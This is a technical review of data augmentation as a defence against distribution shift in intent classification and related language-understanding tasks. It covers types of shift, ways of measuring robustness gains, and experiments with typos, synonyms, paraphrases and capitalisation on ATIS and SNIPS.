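# Data augmentation as a defence against distribution shift in intent classification and language understanding

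## Intent classification, distribution shift and data augmentation

Intent classification is the task of assigning a user's request to one of a fixed list of purposes, such as "book a flight" or "cancel a booking". Chatbots, voice assistants and telephone systems depend on it because the label determines what the software does next. Developers usually train an intent classifier on some thousands of requests that people have labelled by hand. Real customers spell worse than the people who wrote those examples and phrase requests in ways the examples don't cover, so the classifier makes more mistakes. This is a case of distribution shift, which is any difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Data augmentation is a common defence, in which developers add training examples by transforming existing ones, generating new ones or asking people to write more.

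### One request, from text to label

A small airline assistant might have four intents: find a flight, cancel a booking, change a booking, and ask about baggage. When a customer types "show me morning flights from Boston to Denver", the assistant needs to identify the intent, which is to find a flight, and the details, or slots, which are the departure city (Boston), the arrival city (Denver) and the time of day (morning). Slot labelling marks the words that carry these details. The model labels every word, and words such as "show" and "me" are labelled as outside any slot.

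For the intent, the classifier computes one score per purpose and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function. With K intents and scores z_1 to z_K, the probability that request x has intent k is

P(y = k | x) = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

Scores of 3, 1, 0 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.81, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.04, so the assistant starts a flight search. The probabilities always sum to one over the known intents, so even a request for a soup recipe gets an airline label unless the developer has provided for out-of-scope requests, which fit none of the intents.

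Chen, Zhuo and Wang (2019), in *BERT for Joint Intent Classification and Slot Filling*, trained one model for both tasks. Training maximises the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to the correct intent and the correct slot labels. On ATIS, a standard collection of flight enquiries with 4,478 training requests, 21 intents and 120 slot labels, the model classified 97.5% of test intents correctly and got the intent and every slot right in 88.2% of test requests.

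### Fine-tuned models and prompted models

The model of Chen and colleagues started from BERT, a language model introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) and already trained on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia. It therefore did not have to learn English from 4,478 flight enquiries alone. BERT's pretraining needs no human labels. The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces in a text, hides most of them, and trains the model to predict the originals from the words on both sides.

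Fine-tuning then adapts the pretrained model to a task. The developer adds an output layer with K × H weights, where H is the length of the vector that BERT produces for the whole sentence, and continues training on the labelled requests. For 21 intents (K = 21) and the smaller version of BERT (H = 768), the new layer has 16,128 weights. Training adjusts these along with BERT's original 110 million.

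Pretraining already supplies some of the variety that a labelled set lacks. One test request in Chen and colleagues' work mentions "mother joan of the angels". An older model without BERT's pretraining labelled this as an object and classified the request as a restaurant booking, while the BERT model recognised it as a film. Chen and colleagues suggest that BERT learned this from the film's Wikipedia entry. Augmentation can help only with gaps that pretraining has left, so results for one model may not carry over to a better-trained one.

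Two other models, RoBERTa and T5, recur in the evidence. In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) replicated BERT's pretraining, found that BERT was "significantly undertrained", and improved the training to produce RoBERTa. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues (2019) introduced T5 in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*. T5 takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, so it classifies by writing the name of the label and can in principle write a word that isn't a label.

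A large language model can classify intents without task-specific training when the developer puts the task in the prompt. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025), the prompt contains a task description, the list of intents, a definition of the out-of-scope label, the preceding utterances, the required output format and the request itself.

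This has not made fine-tuned classifiers obsolete. *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?* (Rodrigues and Vas, 2026) compared a fine-tuned RoBERTa with Claude Haiku 4.5, which received the list of labels but no examples. RoBERTa scored 95.9% on ATIS and Haiku 84.1%, partly because ATIS has odd compound labels, such as "flight+airfare", that a prompted model does not reproduce exactly. On CLINC150, a dataset with 150 intents from ten domains, the two were about level, at 89.1% and 88.5%. RoBERTa typically answered in 2.4 milliseconds and Haiku in 981. The comparison also depends heavily on how much labelled data a developer has. Pecher and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026), found that fine-tuned models need about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted ones, but can need thousands to beat them when there are only two classes.

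A model that works from a prompt alone has no task training set to augment. Augmentation remains relevant to fine-tuned models, and large language models are used in augmentation mostly to generate the extra examples.

### Three neighbouring tasks

Much of the best-controlled evidence comes from other language tasks, where researchers have larger datasets and know their flaws better.

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and predicts whether the premise implies the hypothesis (entailment), contradicts it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In an example from Raffel and colleagues, "I hate pigeons" entails "My feelings towards pigeons are filled with animosity." The two main datasets are SNLI, whose premises are photo captions, and MNLI, whose roughly 392,000 training pairs draw on genres including fiction, letters, government documents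 and telephone calls. Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in both datasets.

In reading comprehension, the model answers a question about a passage. In the usual form, used in the SQuAD dataset, the answer is a span of the passage, and the model predicts where it starts and ends.

Semantic parsing turns a sentence into a formal expression that a computer can execute. "Flights from Boston to Denver before noon" might become a database query with two cities and a time limit. An intent and its slots form a very simple parse, with one purpose and a flat list of details, while full semantic parsing allows expressions to be nested inside one another.

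### What can shift

Write P_train(x, y) for the probability of finding request x with label y in the training data, and P_use(x, y) for the same probability in deployment. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which these two joint distributions differ. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

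and the standard types of shift differ in which factor moves.

In covariate shift, the distribution of requests, P(x), changes, while the right label for any given request, P(y | x), stays the same. For example, "any redeyes 2 denver tmrw" is rare in a training set written by paid annotators and common on phones, but it is a request to find a flight in both.

In label shift, the mix of intents, P(y), changes, but the way people express each intent, P(x | y), stays the same. For example, a customer who says "I can't make my flight to Denver" may want to cancel the flight or change it. Suppose customers with either intent are equally likely to say this, and cancellations outnumber changes four to one in the training data. The best guess is then "cancel", with probability 0.8. If the ratio reverses during the week of a snowstorm, the best guess becomes "change", even though customers still express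 each intent in the same way.

In concept shift, the correct labels change while the requests stay the same. For example, the correct label for "Can I bring a second bag?" changes from baggage to purchase when an airline starts selling extra bags in the chat and adds an intent for purchases (see also the discussion of requests outside the label set). The terminology can be confusing because *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers, uses "label shift" for what is called concept shift here.

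Moreno-Torres and colleagues associate covariate shift with problems where the input determines the label, and label shift with problems where the label produces the input. Intent classification fits both descriptions, because the annotator chooses a label from the words, but the customer's intent came first and produced those words. Deployed assistants are likely to face both kinds of shift together, since a snowstorm changes what people want and how they phrase it. When P(x) and P(y | x) both change, Moreno-Torres and colleagues judged the problem "impossible to solve" with the methods available in 2012.

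For augmentation, it is more useful to divide shifts coarsely into wording shift and structural shift. In wording shift, the kinds of request and their labels stay the same, but the words, spellings or styles change. In structural shift, requests are built or labelled differently, through new syntax, new combinations of familiar parts, several intents in one message, or new or redefined labels. The formal division does not separate the two in the same way. "Shwo me flihgts to Denver" and a grammatical sentence with an unfamiliar nesting of clauses are both formally covariate shifts. But a program can produce the misspelling from an existing example without understanding it, while producing the new structure with a correct label requires somebody to know how the parts combine.

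Distribution shift may reduce accuracy only slightly. The larger version of BERT, trained on MNLI, correctly labelled 86.7% of test pairs from the training genres and 85.9% of those from other genres. Losses can be much larger when the model relies on a spurious cue, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) traces such cues to a background factor that is correlated with both the text and the label, where the correlation with the label is specific to the training data. Its example is a classifier trained on patient records from several hospitals. One hospital sees more cases of a disease and also begins its notes with its own boilerplate, so the boilerplate predicts the disease in the training data but not at a new hospital. In SNLI and MNLI, negation words in the hypothesis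 predict "contradiction" because crowdworkers often negated a sentence to contradict it. Models can score well on these datasets using only the hypothesis.

### Families of augmentation

The methods differ in how they change the request and where the new label comes from. Each example in the table starts from "I want to cancel my flight to Denver", labelled "cancel a booking".

| Family | What happens to the request | Example | Label |
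|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | A program adds typos or deletes, swaps or inserts words | "I want to cancle my fligt to Denver" | Stays |
| Paraphrase | A person or model rewords it | "Please call off my trip to Denver" | Stays |
| Counterfactual edit | A person or program makes the smallest change that makes another label correct | "I want to change my flight to Denver" | Becomes "change a booking" |
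| Adversarial data collection | People write requests until a given model gets one wrong | "Denver's off, give someone else my seat" | The writer supplies it, and others may check it |
| Generation | A language model writes new requests for a given intent | "meeting got moved, drop the Denver booking pls" | The prompt fixes it in advance |
| Recombination | A program joins or exchanges parts of existing examples | "I want to cancel my flight to Denver and check in a bag" | The program assembles it from the parts |

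Noise and paraphrase are forms of label-preserving augmentation, meaning that they are meant to alter an example without changing its correct label. They don't always succeed. A program that deletes random words will eventually delete the "not" from "do not cancel my flight" and keep the original label, which is now wrong.

Back-translation is the most common automatic way to paraphrase. One translation model turns the request into another language, say German, and a second turns it back into English. "Can I take a second bag?" may return as "May I bring another suitcase?" The method takes little effort and produces fluent sentences, but it tends towards standard phrasing. It can also change the meaning. If "red-eye" is translated literally, a request about an overnight flight becomes one about an eye condition.

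### Why adding examples can work

Augmentation replaces the training distribution with a mixture:

P_mix = (1 − λ) · P_train + λ · P_aug

Here P_aug is the distribution the added examples are drawn from, and λ is their share of the enlarged set. A developer who adds 2,000 examples to 8,000 has λ = 0.2. Fine-tuning lowers the average error over the training set, so mistakes on kinds of example that are more common in the mixture count for more.

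Augmentation can help through coverage, the extent to which the added examples contain the variations of the shifted data. Suppose 1% of the original requests contain a typo, all of the added ones do, and the added ones make up 20% of the training set. The share of misspelled requests then rises from 1% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100% = 20.8%, and mistakes on them count about twenty times as much in training as before. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) describes an older statistical remedy for covariate shift, which weights each training example by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. Weighting can only change how much the existing requests count, while augmentation can add requests that the training set lacks.

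The other way is to break a spurious cue, and the added examples need not resemble the shifted data to do this. Suppose the airline collected its data during a storm in Denver, and of the 1,000 requests that mention Denver, 900 are cancellations and 100 are flight searches. "Denver" then predicts "cancel". An annotator makes a counterfactual edit of each request, turning cancellations into searches and searches into cancellations, but leaves the city unchanged. The combined 2,000 requests contain 1,000 of each intent, so "Denver" no longer predicts the intent, and a classifier that relies on the city alone gets half of them wrong.

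The same formula explains the harm. If 10% of the added examples are mislabelled and λ = 0.2, those errors make up only 2% of the whole set, but they fall among the kind of request the developer hoped the model would handle better. A larger λ also gives less weight to ordinary requests, which are usually still the majority in use. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010) studied this trade-off for the case where the extra data are a few genuine labelled examples from the new setting. They showed that the best weighting depends on how far apart the two distributions are, the size of each sample and how flexible the model is. There is no reason to expect a single good λ for every augmentation method.

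### No defence against every shift

No training method can be robust to arbitrary shift without assumptions about how the new data relate to the old. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved a sharper version of this. Their learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one, and they consider three assumptions that might let it succeed:

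1. The unlabelled data look similar in the two settings.
2. Some single classifier of the kind under consideration does well in both.
3. The shift is a covariate shift, so that any given input keeps its label.

Assumptions 1 and 2 together are enough, but Assumption 3 with only one of them guarantees nothing. For any algorithm and any sample sizes, the new data can be labelled so that, with probability at least one half, the learner gets at least half of the labels wrong.

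The proof that assumptions 1 and 3 are not enough is based on points spaced at small equal steps along a line. The training data occupy the odd-numbered points, all with label 0, and the new data occupy the even-numbered points. With small enough steps, the two sets are arbitrarily close by the proof's measure of distance. Covariate shift holds trivially, because no point belongs to both sets and so none can change its label. Yet the even-numbered points could all have label 0 or all have label 1. The learner receives the same data in both cases, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so in at least one case it is wrong at least half the time.

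Most requests longer than a few words never recur exactly, so knowing that the same sentence keeps the same label helps little with sentences the classifier has not seen. Unlabelled requests from the new setting may not help either. Ben-David and colleagues describe two problems that the learner cannot tell apart, where reweighting the training data towards the new requests makes the classifier succeed in one and fail in the other.

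The theorems apply to a learner with no labelled examples from the new setting. Augmentation supplies substitutes for those examples, but it relies on the developer's assumptions about how they should be labelled. A developer who adds misspelled requests under their old labels assumes that spelling does not change intent. This is nearly always true for typos, and the same assumption holds most of the time for machine paraphrases. For new combinations of intents, the correct label depends on rules that the developer has to get right. Performance on variations that nobody added depends on how the pretrained model generalises, which has to be measured.

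## How a gain in robustness is measured

Measuring a gain in robustness requires two models and two test sets. The original test set comes from the same source as the training data, and the shifted test set differs from it in a way that matters in use. Suppose an intent classifier, A, scores 95% on the original test set and 75% on the shifted one. After retraining with augmented data, the new model, B, scores 94% and 88% on the same tests.

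| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Drop from original to shifted test, model A | 95 − 75 | 20 points |
| Drop from original to shifted test, model B | 94 − 88 | 6 points |
| Gain on the shifted test | 88 − 75 | 13 points |
| Cost on the original test | 95 − 94 | 1 point |
| Relative error reduction on the shifted test | (25 − 12) / 25 | 52% |

Relative error reduction helps compare gains that start from different levels. A rise in accuracy from 50% to 52% removes 4% of the errors, while a rise from 95% to 97% removes 40%. The measure can also make a tiny change look large. Going from 99.0% to 99.5% halves the errors, but on a test of 1,000 requests the difference is five requests.

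B gains 13 points on shifted requests and loses 1 point on the rest, so it makes fewer mistakes overall when more than one request in fourteen, or about 7%, is shifted.

### Effective robustness

The drop in accuracy from the original test to the shifted test is a poor measure by itself. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model that scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted test, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second model has a much larger drop but is better on both tests. Accuracy on shifted data is also misleading by itself, because a model that is better at the task in general usually does better on shifted data too.

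Taori and colleagues therefore compare each model with ordinary models of the same original accuracy. They define the effective robustness of a model f as

ρ(f) = shifted(f) − β(original(f))

where β(x) is the shifted accuracy expected of an ordinary model whose original accuracy is x. Suppose ordinary models in the invented example lie on the line "shifted = original − 20". A model with B's original accuracy of 94% should then reach 74%. B reaches 88%, so it has 14 points of effective robustness, and A has none.

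One of those 14 points comes from B's loss on the original test, which lowered the accuracy expected of it on the shifted test. A model can therefore gain effective robustness by getting worse on the original test. On a test built from video frames, Taori and colleagues found that adversarially trained image models had 6.7 points of effective robustness on average, but for one common architecture this training lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by 8.5 points on average. They therefore also require a positive gain in shifted accuracy over the same model without the intervention. In the table, that gain is 13 points.

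A straight line in raw percentages, such as "original − 20", cannot hold at every level of accuracy. It predicts negative accuracy for models that score below 20% and only 80% for a perfect model. Researchers usually transform both axes before fitting the line, using the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), or the similar probit, which both stretch the scale near 0 and 100%. A line of slope 1 on the logit scale means that the shift divides every model's odds of a correct answer by the same constant. A's odds fall from 19 to 1 on the original test to 3 to 1 on the shifted one, a factor of about 6.3. The same factor takes a 94% model to 71%, which would give B nearly 17 points of effective robustness instead of 14. The two lines differ much more for a 99% model, where the logit line predicts 94% on the shifted test and the raw line predicts 79%.

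Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 image models for *Accuracy on the Line* and found that, on the transformed scale, accuracy on the original test explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy on the shifted test for several shifts. Changing the amount of ordinary training data moved models along the fitted line but not off it. More data of the same kind can therefore raise accuracy on the shifted test without adding any effective robustness.

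Similar lines appear in language tasks. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) tested SQuAD-trained models on new questions about other kinds of text. Their average F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and correct answers, was 3.8 points lower on New York Times articles, 14.0 points lower on Reddit posts and 17.4 points lower on Amazon reviews. People scored well above the lines, so harder questions cannot fully explain the drops.

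*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to over 350 models and 16 datasets. Two training methods designed to increase robustness left models on the ordinary line, while models prompted with a few examples lay above it. But the best fine-tuned model matched the best prompted one on shifted data and scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, so a developer might still prefer the fine-tuned model.

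Some shifts produce no such line. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, varied the size and training of models on MNLI and tested them on ANLI, a set of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool models. As MNLI accuracy rose, ANLI accuracy first fell and then recovered. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that the relation can become almost inverse when models memorise wrong labels. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, show that even a good line can result from averaging over very different shifted examples, and so may hide failures. Measuring effective robustness therefore requires a line fitted for the shift in question. A study with two or three classifiers has too few points to fit one, so it has to rely on the gain in accuracy on shifted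 data and any loss on the original data.

### Controls that change the verdict

The meaning of B's 13 points depends on how the developers ran the comparison. If one program put typos into both the added training data and the shifted test, the test is aligned, and B may have learned only that program's typos. An unaligned test, such as one with reworded requests, shows whether the benefit extends beyond those typos. Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 image models and found that robustness to machine-made distortions often carried over little or not at all to naturally different photographs.

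B also had more training data. If A learned from 8,000 requests and B from those plus 2,000 edited ones, a size-matched control learns from 10,000 ordinary requests. If that control scores 78% on the shifted test, only 10 of the 13 points are due to the kind of data added. A cost-matched control instead adds as many ordinary requests as the money spent on edits would buy. If an edited request costs three times as much as an ordinary one, 2,000 edits cost the same as 6,000 ordinary requests, so the control should have 14,000 in total.

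A model trained on real data from the new setting provides the other reference point. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) made this comparison with real chatbot prompts, divided by date, user group and location. They fine-tuned some models on one part of the data and others on data that included a second part, then compared their answers to prompts from the second part. With equal amounts of training data, the models trained without the second part lost 73% of the comparisons on average, as judged by a language model. This does not mean that their accuracy was 73% lower.

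The measured gain also depends on the source of the test variations. In *Brittlebench* (2026), Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks and recorded the loss from the most damaging change of each type. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points on average from word-level changes such as typos, but only 0.4 from paraphrases by another language model. Claude may be robust to rewording, but language models may also rewrite questions in a more standard form that is easier to answer. The test would then underestimate the damage from human rewording. GPT-5, run with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 points from word-level changes and 5.7 from paraphrases, so machine paraphrases do lower some models' scores.

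Each altered request also needs a check that its original label still holds, because if the alteration changed the correct label, a model that changes its answer may be right. Romanou and colleagues used a language model to check this and had three people label samples of the riskiest changes. They found that 99.8% of the judged cases kept all the information needed for the answer. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, used the stricter criterion that the meaning must stay the same, and a language model accepted only 74% of word-level changes.

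Researchers who keep a clean version of every altered request can see changes in individual answers that average accuracy hides. Tran describes a perturbation that swaps easily confused words and has almost no net effect on accuracy for any model tested. Around fifty answers changed for each model, but the newly wrong answers and the newly right ones cancelled out.

Chance can produce small differences too. On a test of 500 requests, a score of 94% has a 95% margin of about ±2 points, so B's 1-point loss may be due to chance. Scores also vary with the random seed used in training, which sets choices such as the order of the examples. For this reason, Bogachov, Letov and Zhao (2026), in *The Hidden States Cookbook*, trained each of their intent classifiers with ten seeds. With the standard output layer of a small Llama model, adding greetings and off-topic remarks to BANKING77, a set of banking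 requests, lowered F1 from 88.8 to 87.7. The standard deviation across seeds was 1.0 for the clean version and 0.6 for the noisy one, so a single pair of runs could easily have shown no loss, or twice the loss.

Finally, developers should not tune on the shifted test, which includes using its scores to choose among the intermediate versions of a model that a training run produces. They should make that choice on a separate validation set, with its own variations where possible. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026), for example, uses different prompt formats for each split of the data, so a method cannot benefit from having seen the test formats.

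### Kinds of shifted test

Perturbation suites apply programmed changes to an existing test set. They take little effort to make, and each altered example can be compared with its original, but they cover only the variations that somebody thought to program. Tran's toolkit offers 68 perturbations, from doubled spaces to back-translation, and applies them one at a time so that different studies can use identical changes. *LANTERN* (Kodavali and Singh, 2026) tests language models on repeated characters, word errors and altered answer options.

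Because a suite can produce many versions of one question, it also allows a finer measure than accuracy. Let Y be 1 when the model answers a given version of a question correctly and 0 otherwise. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of Y into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(average of Y for each question) + average of (variance of Y within each question)

The first part reflects how hard the questions are, and the second reflects how much the wording matters. Brittleness is the second part's share of the total variance. For example, two models could both score 90% on ten questions that are each asked in many versions. One always gets nine questions right and the tenth wrong, so its brittleness is zero. The other always gets eight right and answers the remaining two correctly in half of their versions. Its total variance is 0.09, of which 0.05 lies within questions, so its brittleness is 56%.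 Romanou and colleagues found brittleness of up to about half in real models, but they ran each version only once, so they could not separate the effect of wording from randomness in the models' answers.

Challenge sets test for a suspected weakness. HANS, for example, contains sentence pairs in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. Such a set can show that a model relies on a spurious cue, but the model's score is weak evidence of how often that cue causes errors in use. Sets collected by fooling a particular model are also biased, because they are hardest for that model and perhaps for similar models.

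Whole datasets from another source come closer to the unplanned differences found in deployment. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 13 of them for language-understanding tasks. Such datasets vary widely in difficulty. Yuan and colleagues trained a T5 model on Amazon product reviews, where it classified 90.9% of test reviews correctly as positive, negative or neutral. It scored 92.7% on IMDb film reviews, which have no neutral class, and 47.4% on DynaSent, a partly adversarial collection. Testing on IMDb alone would have shown no loss. Yuan and colleagues built a benchmark, BOSS, from datasets that differ in source and meaning and cause large drops in performance.

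Training on one dataset and testing on another is awkward for intent classification because two datasets rarely have the same intents. A classifier trained on the 77 banking intents of BANKING77 cannot be scored on CLINC150 unless someone matches up the labels, and the matching itself introduces differences.

Artificially biased subsamples avoid that problem by creating the shift within one dataset. In *Sampling bias in NLU models*, Li, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2023) imitated a company that can collect requests only from a few similar users. They picked some seed requests, trained BERT on the requests most similar to them, and compared the result with BERT trained on a random control sample of the same size. On SNIPS, a set of voice-assistant requests, training on 1% of the data gave 85.8% accuracy when the sample was random and 34.4% when it was chosen around seeds without regard to intent.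 On ATIS, the random sample gave 66.5% and every biased sample gave at least 70.6%, apparently because the random sample left rare intents with only one or two examples. A fair control should therefore match the number of examples per intent as well as the total.

Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, provide software that varies the strength of such a bias. It concerns data from two sources whose link to the label may change, as with the hospital notes described earlier. The bias is

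log α = log [P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) / P(Y = 1 | Z = 0)]

where Y is the label and Z the source. In their experiments each source and each label makes up half of the data, and the training value is −0.6 in base-10 logarithms. The positive label therefore applies to 20% of texts from source 1 and 80% of those from source 0. A series of tests then moves log α from −1 to 1. At 0 the source carries no information about the label, and at 0.6 the training pattern is exactly reversed.

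Tan and colleagues score models by their accuracy on the combination of source and label where it is lowest. Across five seeds, a model's score on the original distribution did not predict its score on the reversed one, while log α predicted it well. Ordinary training averaged 0.57 on the reversed tests of three datasets. Discarding examples until the source no longer predicted the label raised this to 0.65, and the best of 15 more elaborate methods reached 0.62. Choosing checkpoints by their score on the shifted distribution did not make ordinary training competitive. These are demanding baselines for augmentation because rebalancing needs no new text.

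### Older tests and current models

Some older tests now leave little room for a method to show a benefit. In *Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs*, Chen, Yang and Hayou (2026) found that all their methods scored close to the ceiling when sorting prompts into mathematics, coding and general text. The methods still differed when telling Java requests from Python ones and when handling prompts with mixed intents. In Bogachov and colleagues' experiments with the standard output layer, F1 scores on the clean and noisy versions of CLINC150 differed by only 0.2 points, less than the variation between seeds. But they trained separate classifiers for the noisy version, so this is an aligned comparison and may understate how much noise harms a model trained on clean requests.

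Altering an old test can make it informative again. Romanou and colleagues found that a single perturbation changed the ranking of models in 63% of cases, even on familiar benchmarks. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reports that changing vocabulary lowered the scores of nearly all the language models it covers, and did so more than changing syntax. It also reports that larger models were not consistently more robust.

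No single test can settle which method is best. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) found two image benchmarks where methods that did well on one tended to do badly on the other. *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?* (Liu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) found that improvements in robustness on language tasks depended heavily on the task and dataset. Showing that an augmentation method improves robustness in general requires gains on several kinds of shift, including some that its designers did not have in mind when they chose the added data.

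## Typing noise, rewording and speech errors in intent classifiers

Customers misspell words, type in capitals, abbreviate, and write "reserve" where the training data has "book". Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), in *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, tested whether training a classifier on one of these kinds of noise also protects it against the others. They worked at Amazon and chose seven kinds common in requests to a commercial dialogue service. They trained BERT on intents and slots together, following Chen and colleagues, and used the ATIS and SNIPS datasets.

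The two datasets differ in ways that affect the results. ATIS has 893 test requests, and according to Rodrigues and Vas about 71% of them have the same intent, finding a flight. SNIPS has 700 test requests, spread fairly evenly over seven intents such as playing music.

### Making the noise

Programs made all of the training noise, because human writers would have cost too much. People wrote most of the test noise.

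| Kind | Training noise | Test noise |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | A program applies a list of common abbreviations, drops vowels ("ppl") and swaps in numerals ("2" for "to") | People write them |
| Capitals | A program capitalises half of the words | A program capitalises every word |
| Misspellings | A program imitates slips on a keyboard | A program inserts real human misspellings from a public collection into 15% of the words |
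| Word forms ("book" to "start booking") | A database of 120,000 pairs supplies candidates, and a language model picks the most fluent | People write them |
| Paraphrases | Back-translation through Chinese | People write them |
| Punctuation (ATIS only) | A neural network built to restore punctuation adds it | People add it |
| Synonyms | The WordNet dictionary supplies candidates, and a language model picks the most fluent | People write them |

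Training and test noise come from different sources in every row except capitals, where the same simple rule produces both.

The misspelling program substitutes a letter in 43% of its errors, inserts one in 33%, deletes one in 18% and swaps two neighbouring letters in 6%. New letters come from adjacent keys, so "flights" can become "flithts".

The human writers changed only the carrier phrase, meaning the words outside the slots. In "book a flight from San Jose to NYC", they could replace "book" but not the cities. They skipped requests they could not change naturally, so the human-written tests have only 98 to 243 requests each, and a single request in the smallest test changes the score by about one percentage point.

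Sengupta and colleagues then tuned how much noise to add, trying rates from 10% to 50% for synonyms, 5% to 20% for paraphrases and 15% to 100% for capitals. They kept the rate that best balanced accuracy on clean and noisy requests. They also built two mixtures of all the kinds of noise. The uniform mixture adds 10% of each, while the tuned mixture uses the chosen rates, such as 50% for capitals, 15% for abbreviations and 10% for synonyms. They write in the main text that they tuned on a validation set, but in the appendix they describe a trade-off between "control and treatment sets", their names for the clean and noisy test requests. If they tuned on the test requests, the tuned mixture's scores are somewhat too high.

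### Synonyms, paraphrases and the word "plane"

The table gives intent accuracy on ATIS in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training data | Original test | Synonyms | Paraphrases | Abbreviations | Misspellings | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATIS alone | 97.9 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 85.5 | 97.4 | 72.2 |
| With synonyms | 97.9 | 90.5 | 91.0 | 88.2 | 97.0 | 72.4 |
| With paraphrases | 97.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 | 85.2 | 97.1 | 70.8 |
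| With misspellings | 97.4 | 81.7 | 84.1 | 86.2 | 97.6 | 75.4 |
| With capitals | 97.2 | 82.3 | 83.6 | 84.5 | 97.0 | 98.2 |
| With random word splitting | 95.7 | 87.8 | 87.2 | 84.8 | 97.6 | 74.7 |
| With the tuned mixture | 97.5 | 91.7 | 91.4 | 89.2 | 98.0 | 98.3 |

Replacing words with synonyms cut accuracy from about 98% to 76.8%. Adding synonyms to the training data raised it to 90.5%, and adding paraphrases raised it to 91.8%. These two results differ by only about three requests out of 225, so the remedies are best regarded as equally effective.

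Sengupta and colleagues trace the damage on ATIS to a spurious cue. ATIS has a separate intent for questions about aircraft, and in its training data "plane" goes with that intent while "flight" goes with finding a flight. When a customer writes "plane" to mean "flight", the model predicts the aircraft intent. Such cues are easy to learn from ATIS because its carrier phrases use only 430 different words, against 842 in SNIPS, even though ATIS requests are longer on average. On SNIPS, intent accuracy stayed at 98.5% with both synonyms and paraphrases. The difference between the datasets may be partly because the SNIPS paraphrases stayed closer to the original wording.

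Adding synonyms could help by showing the model words such as "plane" in requests for flights, or by making single words less reliable as cues. The result for random word splitting suggests that the second effect is large. This method sometimes breaks a word into odd pieces during training, such as "fly" into "f" and "ly". It adds no synonyms, yet it raised accuracy on the synonym test by 11.0 points, compared with 13.7 for adding synonyms. A model that cannot always recognise "flight" has to use the rest of the sentence. This would also explain why training with misspellings and training with capitals each raised accuracy on synonyms by about five points. Sengupta and colleagues ran no size-matched control, so part of these gains may come from more training.

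### Broken words and capital letters

BERT reads text as subword tokens, which are pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most common words have their own token, but "WOULD" in capitals does not, so BERT receives "W", "O", "U" and "LD". When a customer types everything in capitals, nearly the whole sentence is split into similar fragments.

Text in all capitals cut intent accuracy to 23.3% on SNIPS and 72.2% on ATIS, where a program that always answered "find a flight" would score about 71%. Training on capitals restored almost all of the lost accuracy, bringing it to 98.7% on SNIPS and 98.2% on ATIS. Training on any other single kind of noise left accuracy on capitalised SNIPS text at 29.1% or lower. A synonym or a typo changes only a few words, whereas capitals leave the model almost nothing familiar, and it can learn what the new word pieces mean only by seeing them with their labels.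 Developers can also avoid the problem by converting all text to lower case before classification, but this removes the capitals that mark names.

Sengupta and colleagues conclude that capitals are unrelated to every other kind of noise, which holds for intents, but their slot results on ATIS are more mixed. Slot F1, which counts both missed and wrongly marked slots, rose on capitalised requests from 22.7 to 50.1 after training on misspellings and to 36.2 after training on abbreviations. Like capitals, both kinds of noise break words into small pieces. The same training did not improve slot F1 on capitalised SNIPS requests, so the transfer is unreliable.

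Misspellings barely affected intent classification, even without augmentation. One misspelled word rarely hides the purpose of a request, but it may be the word that fills a slot, as when "nite" replaces "night". Training on misspellings raised slot F1 on misspelled ATIS requests from 86.5 to 94.6. The keyboard simulation was therefore realistic enough to help with errors people had really made. Sengupta and colleagues also added misspellings to an extra round of BERT's pretraining, but this raised F1 only to 86.8.

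Stray punctuation lowered slot F1 on ATIS to 87.8, because the model treated a full stop as part of a city name or missed a city next to a comma. Training on punctuation raised F1 to 93.5. Training on paraphrases raised it to 93.1, because the translation system that produced them happened to insert punctuation too.

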